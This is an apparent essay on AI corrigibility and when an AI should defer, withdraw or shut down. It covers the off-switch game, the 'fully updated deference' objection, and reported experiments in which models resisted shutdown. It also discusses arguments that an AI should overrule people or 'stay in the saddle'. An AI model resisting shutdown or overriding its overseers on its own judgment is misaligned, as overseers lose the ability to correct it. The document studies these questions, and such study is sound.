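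If people decide for themselves whether to keep the AI, the least wise may be the most confident that they need no help, and may send it away before it has taught them anything. People who love depending on it will never send it away. Asking again every few years doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining an AI on people's latest preferences, since Bob, once converted, would ask for more conspiracy theories.

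The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, though the odds were identical. A vote on whether people would be *safe* without the AI might go differently from a vote on whether they would be *free* without it. The paper also reports that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. So people who have chosen the AI's help every day for twenty years may rate it highly partly because they kept choosing it.

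An agreed procedure could avoid some of these problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by everyone affected. Such a standard could specify when an assistant's guidance should end, what evidence would count and who would examine it. It need not require people to match their ideal selves. Medical tests of a patient's capacity to consent offer a more modest model. They separate a person's own wishes from the effects of coercion or illness, and a patient can pass and still make a choice the doctor thinks foolish.

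But an AI might coach people to pass a test without making them any wiser, as schools sometimes do with exams, and then leave too early. The procedure might also never let it leave, for example by requiring everyone to pass. The choice of examiners could cause trouble too. Hibbard suggests that the people whose values already count should decide by consensus which new beings to include, with parents answering for children too young to judge. If people who had passed the test decided in the same way who else was wise enough, they could keep everyone else under guidance indefinitely.

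The procedure also needs evidence that the AI hasn't shaped. The obvious way to get it is to compare people who live with the AI to people who live without it, but Carroll and colleagues admit it is hard to say in practice what an AI's absence would look like. If everyone relied on the AI, there would be nobody to compare them with.

A trial might work better. The AI could withdraw from one kind of decision for a year, while still guarding against disasters, and examiners could see how people managed. A failed trial would do much less harm than a mistaken shutdown. People who loved depending on the AI would want it back on the first day, so they would have to agree on the length of the trial beforehand, while they still had their old values. The AI would then have a fixed target for that year, and it would have to refuse requests to return even from people who had good reasons for changing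 their minds.

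## 2016 to 2026: when a better human gives the AI more reason to defer

An AI that refuses a request relies on its own view of what people want, which may be wrong. Assistance games model an AI that allows for that possibility. In the version that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines, a human and a robot, which can be any AI system, always receive the same reward. The human knows the function that determines the reward, while the robot knows only how likely each candidate function is. Both gain when the human teaches the robot, though neither has teaching or learning as a goal.

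*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes that people choose roughly in line with their utility function but couldn't write it down correctly. That function could represent their idealised preferences, *U*\*. A person's choices would then be evidence of *U*\*, departing from it when the person makes a mistake. People close the guidance gap by making fewer mistakes, while the AI's target, *U*\*, stays the same throughout the game.

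### Asking before booking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a single decision by a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. Switching the robot off is worth 0, whether the robot or the human does it.

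"The Off-Switch Game" shows that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human will allow it if it is good and block it if it is bad. The robot then has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it is very confident about the action.

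Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the result with an example from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Rob can do one of three things:

- Do nothing, which is worth 0.
- Book without asking, which is worth 10 on average.
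- Ask Alice. There is a 60% chance that the booking is good for her, and good bookings are worth 30 on average. If it is bad she says no, and nothing happens. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18.

Asking is worth 8 more than booking outright because it avoids bad bookings, which have a 40% chance of happening and an average value of −20.

Now suppose Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer, with probability *e*, whether the right answer is yes or no. Neth uses this kind of error in another example. With Russell's numbers, Alice approves a good booking with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so asking is worth

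$$18(1-e)-8e=18-26e$$

This is more than 10 as long as *e* is below 4/13, or about 31%.

| Alice's error rate | Book without asking | Ask first | What Rob does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 18 | Asks |
| 10% | 10 | 15.4 | Asks |
| 40% | 10 | 7.6 | Books without asking |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | Books without asking |

If Alice's error rate falls from 40% to 10%, the value of asking her rises from 7.6 to 15.4. Rob then starts to ask before booking, because her answers are now reliable enough to make asking worthwhile. Its goal hasn't changed, and nobody has given it a rule about respecting Alice.

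However, Rob keeps acting even when deferring to Alice. When Alice errs 40% of the time, Rob books the hotel every time. When she errs 10% of the time, Rob still finds the hotel, but proposes it to her and books it only if she approves, which she does 58% of the time. If she never errs, she approves it 60% of the time. If Alice can't book hotels herself, Rob's marginal contribution rises as she improves, from 10 when she errs 40% of the time to 18 when she never errs. The off switch cancels only one action and then the game ends, so the game doesn't show whether Rob would accept a lasting shutdown.

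An improvement in the human can even make an idle AI start acting. Suppose the booking's value is between −60 and 40, so booking without asking is worth −10. Asking is then worth 8 − 26*e*. If Alice errs 40% of the time, this is −2.4, so Rob neither asks nor books. If she errs 10% of the time, it is 5.4, so Rob proposes the hotel and books it if she agrees.

### Large and small mistakes

A constant error rate is unrealistic, since people are less likely to mistake a terrible hotel for a wonderful one than to misjudge two that are nearly as good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a "noisily rational" human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If *U* is the value of the action, this human allows it with probability

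$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)}$$

The number β measures how erratic the person is. When β is 10, the person allows an action worth 30 about 95% of the time, but one worth 5 only 62% of the time. When β is 2, they allow the action worth 5 about 92% of the time. As people improve, β falls, and they allow more of the good actions and fewer of the bad ones. Deferring to them is therefore worth more, as it was with a constant error rate.

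When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring over the best alternative is

$$\Delta=\sigma^{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′(*U*) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's answers depend closely on the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if something unrelated to that value, such as a lightning strike, reversed its choice as often as the human does.

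In the paper's example of when a robot shouldn't defer, a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a fault in its driving, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Twenty years later, the same person might notice that the car was going too fast for the snow, which would give it good reason to let them take over.

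### From inferring to obeying

An AI can also take orders instead of making proposals. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with robots that try to work out what the person wants. At each step, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. An action's value depends on how much weight the person gives to each of its features, and the robot has to infer these weights from the orders.

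Milli and colleagues measured how often a robot followed orders and its "autonomy advantage", the extra reward it earned compared with a robot that always obeys. They proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. They also proved that if a robot learns the weights correctly, its advantage ends up equal to all the reward lost through the human's errors. For example, if the best actions earn 10 on average and the person's orders earn 7, the robot's advantage approaches 3. If the person improves until the orders earn 9.5, the robot can gain at most 0.5 by disobeying, and if the orders earn 10, it can gain nothing.

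They also ran simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, using random weights and features and a noisily rational person. The robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When the person was more erratic, the robot's eventual advantage was larger but took longer to grow, because the person's orders were less informative. The simulated person's mistakes followed a formula, and real people's mistakes may follow very different patterns.

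The theorem supports Yudkowsky's argument that an AI following people's volitions would follow their votes once the two matched. But the robot obeys the person's orders only because the person has stopped making mistakes, and it would go back to overruling the person if the mistakes returned.

The robot also has to recognise that the person has improved. Suppose Rob is 90% sure that a hotel is good for Alice, that a good booking would help her as much as a bad one would hurt her, and that she used to answer wrongly 20% of the time. If she says no, Rob's confidence in the hotel falls to 69%, so Rob would still book it if free to ignore her answer. If Alice now errs only 2% of the time, her refusal should lower Rob's confidence to about 16%, and Rob should listen to her. If Rob still assumes the old error rate, it will overrule her just as it did before she improved.

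Milli and colleagues found that the best possible robot can choose different actions if it misjudges how rational the person is. A simpler robot, which picks the weights that best explain the orders it has seen, takes the same actions whatever level of rationality it assumes. It is also at least as likely as any other robot of this kind to obey the first order. Both results are for a person whose rationality stays constant, so they don't cover someone who grows wiser while the robot is learning.

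A robot that doesn't know everything a person cares about can do worse than one that simply obeys. Suppose Rob knows that Alice cares about price and comfort but not that she cares about quiet. If she keeps choosing plain, quiet hotels, Rob may take her choices for mistakes and overrule her. In the simulations, robots that were missing relevant features obeyed too little, while robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still ended up with the full advantage over simple obedience. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have chosen to obey that order if it had been the first. If it often would have disobeyed, it probably has the wrong model and should go on obeying. In simulation, a trial of ten orders helped the robots that were missing features and did no harm to the others.

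### An AI that has finished learning

Rob asks Alice because it is uncertain what the booking is worth to her, so it has less reason to ask as it learns more. If Rob knows that the booking is worth 25 to her, booking without asking is worth 25. If her error rate is *e*, asking is worth 25(1 − *e*), because she can only approve the booking or wrongly refuse it. With a 10% error rate, asking is worth 22.5. Even if she never errs, asking is worth no more than 25, so Rob is indifferent.

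In between, Rob can accept less error as it learns. In the table, the booking's average value stays at 10 while the range of values Rob thinks possible narrows.

| Range of possible values | Rob asks if Alice's error rate is below |
|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 30.8% |
| −20 to 40 | 20% |
| −10 to 30 | 10% |
| −5 to 25 | 3.8% |

Whether Rob starts to ask Alice as she improves therefore depends on how much it learns in the meantime. If her error rate falls from 40% to 10% while Rob's range stays at −40 to 60, Rob starts to ask her. If the range narrows to −5 to 25 over the same period, Rob doesn't ask her before or after. Although she has become a much better judge, her error rate would now have to be even lower than 10% for Rob to ask her.

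Designers could keep Rob uncertain on purpose, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a drawback. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies accepts correction more readily but is worse at choosing what to propose, and this problem grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also admit that in their game the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

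Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this worry into an objection to relying on uncertainty to make an AI accept shutdown. Suppose the AI thinks that one of three utility functions is the right one. It starts to pursue the first, then sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button and concludes that the right function must be the second or the third. Here is how its options might compare, with invented scores out of 10:

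| Option | Score by the right function |
|---|---|
| Keep running and compromise between the two functions | 4 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the right one themselves | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then pursue it | 9 |

With only the first two options, the AI shuts down, because people know which function is right and the AI doesn't. The third option removes that advantage, so the AI prevents the shutdown, learns all it can about people's values by watching them, and then does the job better than they would. It may even resist shutdown before it has learned anything, because it expects to learn later.

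Here the button would end the AI's work, so human improvement has a different effect than it does on Rob's proposals. If people became wiser and could reach 8 without the AI, it would still resist shutdown. If they could reach 9, it would be indifferent, and it would prefer to shut down only if they could do better than 9. By then they would have closed the capability gap as well as the guidance gap, and both must close before a maximising AI's marginal contribution falls to zero.

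Convincing the AI that it can never find out which function is right would not give it a reason to defer. It has that reason only if people's behaviour reflects the right function, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If their behaviour carries no information about the function, the AI might as well act on an average of the functions it still considers possible.

### Whether full updating does any harm

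It isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong if the AI has learned *U*\* correctly and refuses to shut down. People get more of what they would want on reflection than if the AI had deferred to them and let them make more mistakes. This reply holds if the right function is among the possibilities the AI started with and the AI draws the correct conclusions from its evidence.

According to Arbital, probably no one knows how to meet these conditions. Any starting assumptions people can now write down would probably lead a powerful AI to a final answer far from what people value. The AI would then resist shutdown, just as it would if its makers had given it the wrong goal directly, and it would resist any attempt to correct the assumptions it learned from.

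Christiano largely accepts the objection. He thinks it shows that making an AI uncertain about people's preferences doesn't avoid the hard part of the problem, which is finding a way of learning that reaches the right answer given unlimited evidence. Many researchers wanted an AI that accepts correction because they doubted that anyone could find such a method. Christiano still sees room for optimism if AIs are a long way from having learned all they can. He also thinks a narrow value learner might learn that people want to be able to correct it, and learn this well enough that full updating would cause little trouble.

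In both the reply and the objection, the AI keeps running once it has learned everything it can, if it still has something to add. They differ only on whether people should mind. Wise people who can't tell whether the AI has learned correctly would have good reason to mind, because they would see it refuse to stop either way.

The argument is weaker if the AI has learned what people value but not all the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that someone may know a crucial fact that the robot lacks and see that its plan would be disastrous. Rob might know exactly what Alice likes in a hotel but not know that her sister works at this one and the two aren't speaking. Its estimate of 25 would then be wrong, and asking her would be worthwhile. As people learn more, they can correct more such errors, unless the AI is learning faster than they are.

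### Reasons not to listen

Neth gives two reasons why even an uncertain AI might not defer. The first is that it might not value learning. The argument for asking Alice resembles I. J. Good's theorem that an agent never expects to do worse by taking free information. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. If Rob gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, it might avoid evidence that could mislead it. Even an agent that maximises expected utility can have reason to refuse free information if it thinks it might update badly, and perfect updating can require more computation than any real system could perform.

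Neth's second reason is that Alice's answer might not reflect her preferences. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. In Neth's example, Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 and asking a perfect judge is worth 40.5. Because asking adds at most 0.5, an error rate of just over 1.2% is enough for Rob to book without asking.

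Rob may still listen to Alice without deferring to her. If her answers are wrong 2% of the time and Rob is free to ignore them, it books the hotel whatever she says. A refusal would probably mean that she dislikes the hotel, but a bad booking loses 5 on average and a good one gains 45, so a 16% chance that she refused by mistake is enough for Rob to book. Rob would therefore do worse if it had to follow her answer, though hearing it does no harm.

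If Alice becomes more honest with herself, her answers become more reliable, which helps with the second problem. Her honesty won't fix a bad microphone, and nothing she does will make Rob value information if its decision method leads it to avoid information. Neth also points out that whether Rob defers now depends on its starting beliefs. The game was meant to spare designers from having to specify people's values correctly, but the right starting beliefs may be just as hard to specify.

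The example shows that deference can fail, not that it usually will. Neth thinks failures could be fairly common because people often send misleading signals about what they want. He also thinks a single failure could be catastrophic if the AI were about to do something irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky orange forever. If the AI is confident enough in the plan, it might carry it out without asking.

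Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach similar conclusions with a robot that learns from a record of a person's choices. Their results, when asking is free, are:

| | Robot is certain what the person wants | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person is perfectly rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
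| Person makes mistakes | Deferring is never best | Depends on the numbers |

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot saw 30 choices by an imperfect person. Robots that kept only their single best guess about the person's preferences never deferred, while robots that also represented their uncertainty sometimes did. They also show that if asking has any downside, a robot that is certain of the person's preferences won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes. For example, when Rob knows the booking is worth 25, asking Alice first would be just as good as booking directly if it took none of her time. Because a question takes a second of her time, Rob books without asking.

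They also found that a person could seem unreliable without making any mistakes. Some options are incomparable because each is better in a different respect. Someone who repeatedly has to choose between two such options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes people can rank everything will interpret this as error. If wise people still have values with no common scale, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people sometimes do, the robot will keep treating some of their choices as mistaken. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they can't rank the options.

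### When people ask the AI to stop

An AI might also defer because people care about having the final say, and not only because it learns something from them. Suppose Rob knows the booking is worth 25, but Alice would lose *r* if it went ahead without her agreement. Booking without asking is then worth 25 − *r*, and asking is worth 25(1 − *e*) as before, so Rob asks if

$$r>25e$$

If Alice errs 40% of the time, Rob asks her only if *r* is more than 10. At a 10% error rate the threshold falls to 2.5, and if she never errs, any positive *r* is enough. So the less often Alice errs, the less she has to care about deciding for herself for Rob to defer to her. Her improvement gives Rob more reason to defer even after he has finished learning, as long as her idealised self cares at all about deciding for herself.

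Elliott Thornley has a theorem that, given certain assumptions, an AI that prefers what would happen if it kept running will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) replies that an AI's preferences may change when someone asks it to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but when told to drop it, the dog would rather drop it.

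A request to shut down could give the AI two reasons to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous. The AI may also care about respecting people's preferences, in which case it would prefer shutting down when asked to resisting, even if everything else turned out the same. An AI that already knew everything relevant would learn nothing from the request, but it could still comply out of respect, just as Rob asks Alice when *r* is large enough.

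Thorstad argues that existing arguments don't establish that it would be hard to make an AI shut down when it is about to cause an existential catastrophe. He doesn't show that AIs will respect requests to shut down in that situation. His reply is also stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary disagreements. If wise people ask a harmless and useful AI to stop because they would rather manage by themselves, their request isn't a sign of danger. To stop, the AI would have to care about that wish or about complying with requests as such.

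Thorstad also discusses experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In later tests on three leading models, a Google DeepMind team found that the resistance disappeared when they told the models either how to let the shutdown happen or that a more capable system would replace them.

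These results fit Thorstad's view that it matters whether people make a shutdown request clear and explain it, but they are weak evidence about an AI with an idealised-preference objective. The models had instructions to finish a task, nothing serious was at stake, and the people giving the instructions were no wiser in one condition than in another. Benavoli and colleagues also mention that most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input meant to take priority over the user's messages. This result is harder to explain by respect.

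Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the AI's other goals. The AI would first compare options by whether they comply with the instruction, and consider how well they accomplish the task only to break ties. It would carry on with the task if told to keep running. Once told to shut down, it would have to comply however much good it could do by resisting, even if it had finished learning.

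The rule doesn't depend on human improvement, because a foolish person's instruction to stop has the same force as a wise person's. If nobody gives that instruction, the AI carries on, however wise everyone has become. The rule could fit an idealised-preference objective if idealised people gave their power to stop the AI absolute priority. If they would accept some limit on that power to prevent a disaster, designers who wanted the rule to be absolute would have to add it separately from that objective.

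Another approach is to make an AI indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained AIs to collect coins in simple grid worlds where pressing a button made the game longer. The AIs learned to choose at random between shorter and longer games, and to collect as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. Such an AI has less reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that a longer run often lets the AI do more good, and that an indifferent AI ignores this however much good is at stake. Indifference also does not make the AI stop once people have improved, because how long it runs does not depend on how much they still need it.

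Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses making shutdown the AI's main goal. An AI that is too weak to shut itself down does best by pursuing whatever other objective people give it. A powerful enough AI can simply shut itself down. The proposal needs safeguards, because the AI might destroy the world while shutting itself down, or first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off. If the proposal works, the AI stops because it has become too capable, even if people are no wiser than before and still need its help.

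## 2021 to 2026: whether the AI should fade away or stay in charge

In 2021 Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, described an AI that would leave once people had matured, a condition that none of these shutdown rules includes. He was discussing Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a paper about which values or principles AI should follow when people disagree about what is valuable. The possible targets it lists range from a person's instructions to what morality requires, and include what the person would want if rational and informed.

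Flint thought every target on the list assumed that people tell the AI what to aim for and it then acts on its own, perhaps coming back now and then for more instructions. He included CEV and Christiano's simulated philosopher, because both extract values from people first and act on them afterwards. He wanted an AI that would leave people with more control over the future as time went on.

Flint compared the AI to a parent minding a child in a sandpit. The parent builds the pit and takes away a shard of glass, but has no plan for the sand. The child plays, learns, and one day can handle sharp things safely. The parent eventually drops out of the child's life. Flint wanted an AI to protect people while they become wise, and to fade away as they become fit to run the world, however long that takes. If they never become fit, it should never leave. He defined growing up as no longer wanting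 to destroy the world or make other people miserable. He thought very few living people had managed it, and didn't count himself among them.

The parent's job is to protect the child, so the parent can leave when that job ends. An AI with an idealised-preference objective would instead aim for whatever sandcastle the child's ideal self would want, and it might go on improving the castle after the child has grown up. Flint's AI fades away because he gives it the role of protector. An AI with an idealised-preference objective would fade away too only if idealised people wanted a protector and nothing more.

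Flint's condition also concerns only what people want. People who wish the world no harm may still be unable to stop an epidemic, so they could be fit to run the world in his sense and still have a large capability gap.

Christiano had already proposed an AI that protects people while they work out what they want, and he agreed with Flint on that. But he thought the comparison left out what happens outside the sandpit, where other people are building factories and armies and claiming resources in space. Without extreme coordination, the child inherits nothing unless the parent competes for it, so the parent has to gather power and later give it to the child. An AI that had done this could shut down only after handing over what it had gathered to someone able to run it, and it might not shut down even then.

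### The case for staying in the saddle

The commenter jbash thought the whole plan would be bad for people, and that an AI that wanted to do right by them would have to "stay in the saddle".

We know from long experience that the child in the sandpit will grow up, but jbash saw no comparable evidence that adults will become wiser. jbash argued that people have talked about needing wisdom for as long as there have been records, with little to show for it, and that where they do behave better, the cause may be better living conditions. Other commenters were more hopeful. One thought that violence had become less frequent, and that people might be able to become wiser but have little incentive to. Another mentioned Buddhist practices that may strengthen empathy. None of this is good evidence that anyone could make most adults wise. But jbash's doubt is about whether people will improve, and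 Flint had already accepted that the AI should stay if they don't.

Another of jbash's arguments would apply even to people who had improved. Adults aren't fully free now. The law forbids them many things, there are procedures for deciding that someone can't manage their own affairs, and neighbours will restrain a person who looks dangerous enough. Institutions have never stopped restraining adults, and jbash didn't see how an AI could, because it could never leave people free to destroy the world, however much they had matured.

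Flint answered that grown-up people, as he used the term, don't want to destroy it. Another problem is that the argument he was answering doesn't support leaving ordinary decisions with the AI. An AI that steps in only to prevent disasters has already withdrawn, and most adults live under rules of roughly that kind without anyone running their lives for them. The argument does give a reason to keep some restraint on people, and so a reason not to shut the AI down if nothing else could provide that restraint.

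The hardest of jbash's arguments to answer is that, however much human institutions improve, a superintelligence will probably expect to get better results than they can, and it will probably be right. According to jbash, this holds on any measure, including how much freedom each person has. The one exception would be an AI whose overriding goal was to make people sovereign, and that AI would have no reason to wait for them to improve first.

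This leaves out AIs that give people's self-government some weight without making it the overriding goal. Suppose an AI would run a town to a standard of 95 out of 100. The townspeople would manage 55 now and 90 once they are wiser, and running the town themselves is worth another 10 points to their idealised selves. Self-government then scores 65 today, so the AI keeps control, and 100 once the townspeople are wiser, so the AI hands over. Its goal is the same throughout. Nor does the AI do better on every measure. It could give each resident more choice in daily life than a town council would, but it can't let residents run the town while it runs the town itself.

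If self-government is given no weight, though, jbash is right that the AI stays in charge, because the wiser townspeople score 90 and the AI scores 95. jbash allowed one further exception: the AI might "back way, way off" if someone modified themselves to become its equal, though he or she doubted that such a person would still be human. Flint didn't think the word "human" mattered much. If people can improve that far, even jbash's AI would at some point withdraw.

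### Becoming wise instead of simulating it

Another commenter replied that jbash was comparing human rule to an ideal AI that nobody knows how to build, and that if people can't be trusted to run the world, they probably can't be trusted to build an AI to run it. The commenter suggested that actual people could become idealised, instead of an AI simulating idealised people in a virtual setting to find out what they value. Both plans require a definition of an idealised person, but idealising actual people needs no virtual setting, and real people can watch the process at every step and change course if it goes wrong.

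I think the reply is good on the limited question of whether the AI would stop. At the end of a simulation, the AI has an answer but people are as unwise as before, so nobody is ready to take over.

 

After real improvement, the wiser people exist and can make the decisions themselves.

But simulation is harder to tamper with. Christiano pointed out that attackers could easily threaten or manipulate people in the physical world whose growing wisdom everyone is relying on. The AI that supervises their improvement could also influence them, but it could not interfere with a sealed simulation. Real improvement is therefore the safer plan only if the people who are improving can be protected.

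The same commenter suggested a committee of ordinary people, morally improved people and morally improved emulations (computer copies of human minds). The AI could act only when all three groups agreed. Suppose each group approves a good proposal 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. All three then approve about 73% of good proposals and fewer than 1% of bad ones. A later commenter saw that the mistakes might not be independent, because an AI that needs consent to maximise something will look for ways to get that consent. If it can persuade all three groups with the same misleading argument, requiring all three to agree is little safer than requiring the agreement of one.

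Another reply to Flint was that nobody needs to decide now whether the AI should leave, because the protected people can decide if they become wiser. This is sensible, since they would know more than anyone does today. But it works only if the AI accepts their decision, and someone still has to judge whether they have improved.

The reply that changes the dispute most considers a world with just one human, where the commenter thought jbash's position would be "straightforwardly incoherent". If the AI's standard is what this person would want on reflection, and the person now wants exactly that, the AI has no basis for calling them unfit. This argument holds for a person who has improved, but not for one who hasn't, since Fred could be alone in the world and still pick the wrong box. Jbash's examples of restraint, such as stopping people from making their peers miserable, mostly need other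 people to be at risk, so the objection that remains is about power among people.

### What people lose when an AI does things for them

The townspeople's 10 points stood for the value of running things themselves, and whether an AI leaves can depend on that number. That value includes several things people might care about, which aren't all reasons for the same kind of stopping.

One reason for the AI to withdraw is achievement. Climbing a mountain is worth something to a climber partly because it is hard and the climber did it, and a helicopter ride to the top would not have that value. An AI that served the climber's idealised preferences would leave the climbing to the climber. But the climber may still want a weather forecast and a rescue team, and a violinist can be proud of a performance on a violin that someone else made. Achievement therefore gives the AI a reason to withdraw from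 particular tasks while still helping with the things around them. It can even create work for the AI, because people who become very capable may need harder projects before success means anything to them, and some of those projects may be impossible without the AI.

Autonomy over your own life depends mostly on who decides. A passenger who chooses the destination is still in charge, even though someone else drives. This favours the AI handing decisions over to people, even if it still does nearly all the work. But following people's intentions may not be enough to preserve their autonomy. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that AI aligned only to human intention will increasingly remove people's power over the world they live in, partly because interacting with AI affects what they intend. The paper calls this outcome guaranteed, which seems too strong, because an AI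 that serves people's intentions has to leave them any decisions they firmly intend to keep. The danger is that people will gradually stop intending to keep those decisions.

People may also not want to live under a much stronger power, even a gentle one. A servant whose kind master never interferes is still at the master's mercy. Handing over control doesn't remove this complaint if the AI could take it back. Withdrawal doesn't remove it either, because the AI would still decide for itself when a disaster is bad enough to justify returning. Only a shutdown, or an AI too weak to overrule people, would satisfy someone who felt this strongly. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, a forum post that describes itself as written very quickly, comes close to this view. Its writer values individual and group autonomy so highly that they think even well-aligned superintelligent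 agents would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe, and that it would be better never to build them.

| What idealised people care about most | Kind of stopping that fits it best |
|---|---|
| Doing a hard thing by their own effort | Withdrawal from that task |
| Deciding how their own lives go | Handover |
| Not living under a stronger power | Shutdown |
| Results, such as a cure for a disease | None |

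It is uncertain how much of people's wish to do things unaided would survive idealisation. Some of it may come from not knowing how much better the AI would do them, and better-informed people would lose that part. But people still play chess even though they know computers are far better at it, so the wish doesn't always rest on ignorance. It also varies by task. Someone who loves cooking may be happy never to file another tax return. The AI would therefore most likely leave some activities to people and keep doing others.

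Another commenter on Flint's post gave reasons for an AI to leave things to people regardless of how much they enjoy managing alone. Working out exactly what billions of people value may be beyond any computer, and each person is closer to their own values than an outside observer is. Teaching people how to get what they want may take fewer resources than calculating it for them, at least for tasks like fetching a banana from the table. The AI might also have to choose between using a planet to compute what people value and using it as a home for people who enjoy those things. These reasons weaken as computing becomes more efficient, but the one about the planet never fully disappears, because an AI that used all its resources for planning would leave nothing for people to enjoy.

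### Improved people who disagree

An AI can withdraw from one person and keep serving another, as with Lonnie and Tad, but it can't shut down for only one of them. If Lonnie hates living under a superintelligence and Tad relies on it for medicine, they can't both get what they want, even if both are as wise as anyone could be.

Improved humans may not even reach a clear majority. Suppose three fully informed neighbours share a valley that can hold an orchard, a wood or a lake.

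| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Orchard | Wood | Lake |
| Ben | Wood | Lake | Orchard |
| Cleo | Lake | Orchard | Wood |

Two of the three prefer the orchard to the wood, two prefer the wood to the lake, and two prefer the lake to the orchard. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third option will win. None of the three has a guidance gap, so the AI can't settle this by working out what they would want if they were wiser. But if the AI sets the order of the votes, it chooses the outcome.

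A handover to people therefore needs rules about whose decisions count and how to combine them, and the AI can't derive those rules from anyone's wisdom. Gabriel responds to the disagreement by looking for principles that treat people fairly and that people with different values can widely support. Improved people might agree on a voting rule even when they disagree about the valley. If they don't, someone has to impose one. Christiano noted that when several children play together, the parent's choices about the children's surroundings greatly affect how their wishes combine.

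The other two kinds of stopping also distribute power. After a shutdown, the valley may go to whichever neighbour is richest or best armed. A withdrawn AI would intervene only if the quarrel threatened disaster, so the strongest neighbour might take whatever it could without causing one. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* counts both the loss of individual agency and the imposition of some people's will on others as disempowerment. An AI that left to restore people's agency could therefore enable some of them to impose their will on the rest.

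Handing a superintelligence to one person would be worse still if that person hadn't improved as much as everyone thought. A commenter on Flint's post imagined the person in charge sending a murderer to an artificial hell that lasted almost forever. The more the AI can do, the more it matters that vengeful people don't direct it. Wise people might reasonably ask it to keep enforcing a few limits on all of them, and it would otherwise stay out of their lives.

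### Assistants that stop at decisions

Researchers have trained a much weaker assistant to step aside when a person has a choice to make. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) worked with language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start well but then write a long block of code that solves the wrong problem, and the programmer has to find and fix the mistake.

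The method relies on empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions influence what happens next. If Fred is equally likely to pick any of four boxes, and each opens to reveal something different, his choice carries two bits of information about what he ends up with, or none if all four are locked. The measure doesn't depend on which box he ought to want. In assistance games the AI has to learn the person's goals, whereas this method uses empowerment as a substitute for them.

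Ellis and colleagues reasoned that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence on the result, because anyone could have guessed what came next. The assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To build the training examples, they cut a finished program at a random point and asked a language model how likely it found the text that followed. They then kept the longest stretch of *i* tokens, which are short pieces of text, that satisfied

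$$-\log_2\hat{\pi}(\text{next }i\text{ tokens}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta$$

Here π̂ is the model's probability for the whole stretch, so the assistant learns to keep writing while that probability is above 2<sup>−η</sup>. Suppose the model gives the next five tokens probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 50%. Their combined probability is 83% after four tokens and 41% after five. With η at 0.32, the cut-off is about 80%, so the example ends after the fourth token.

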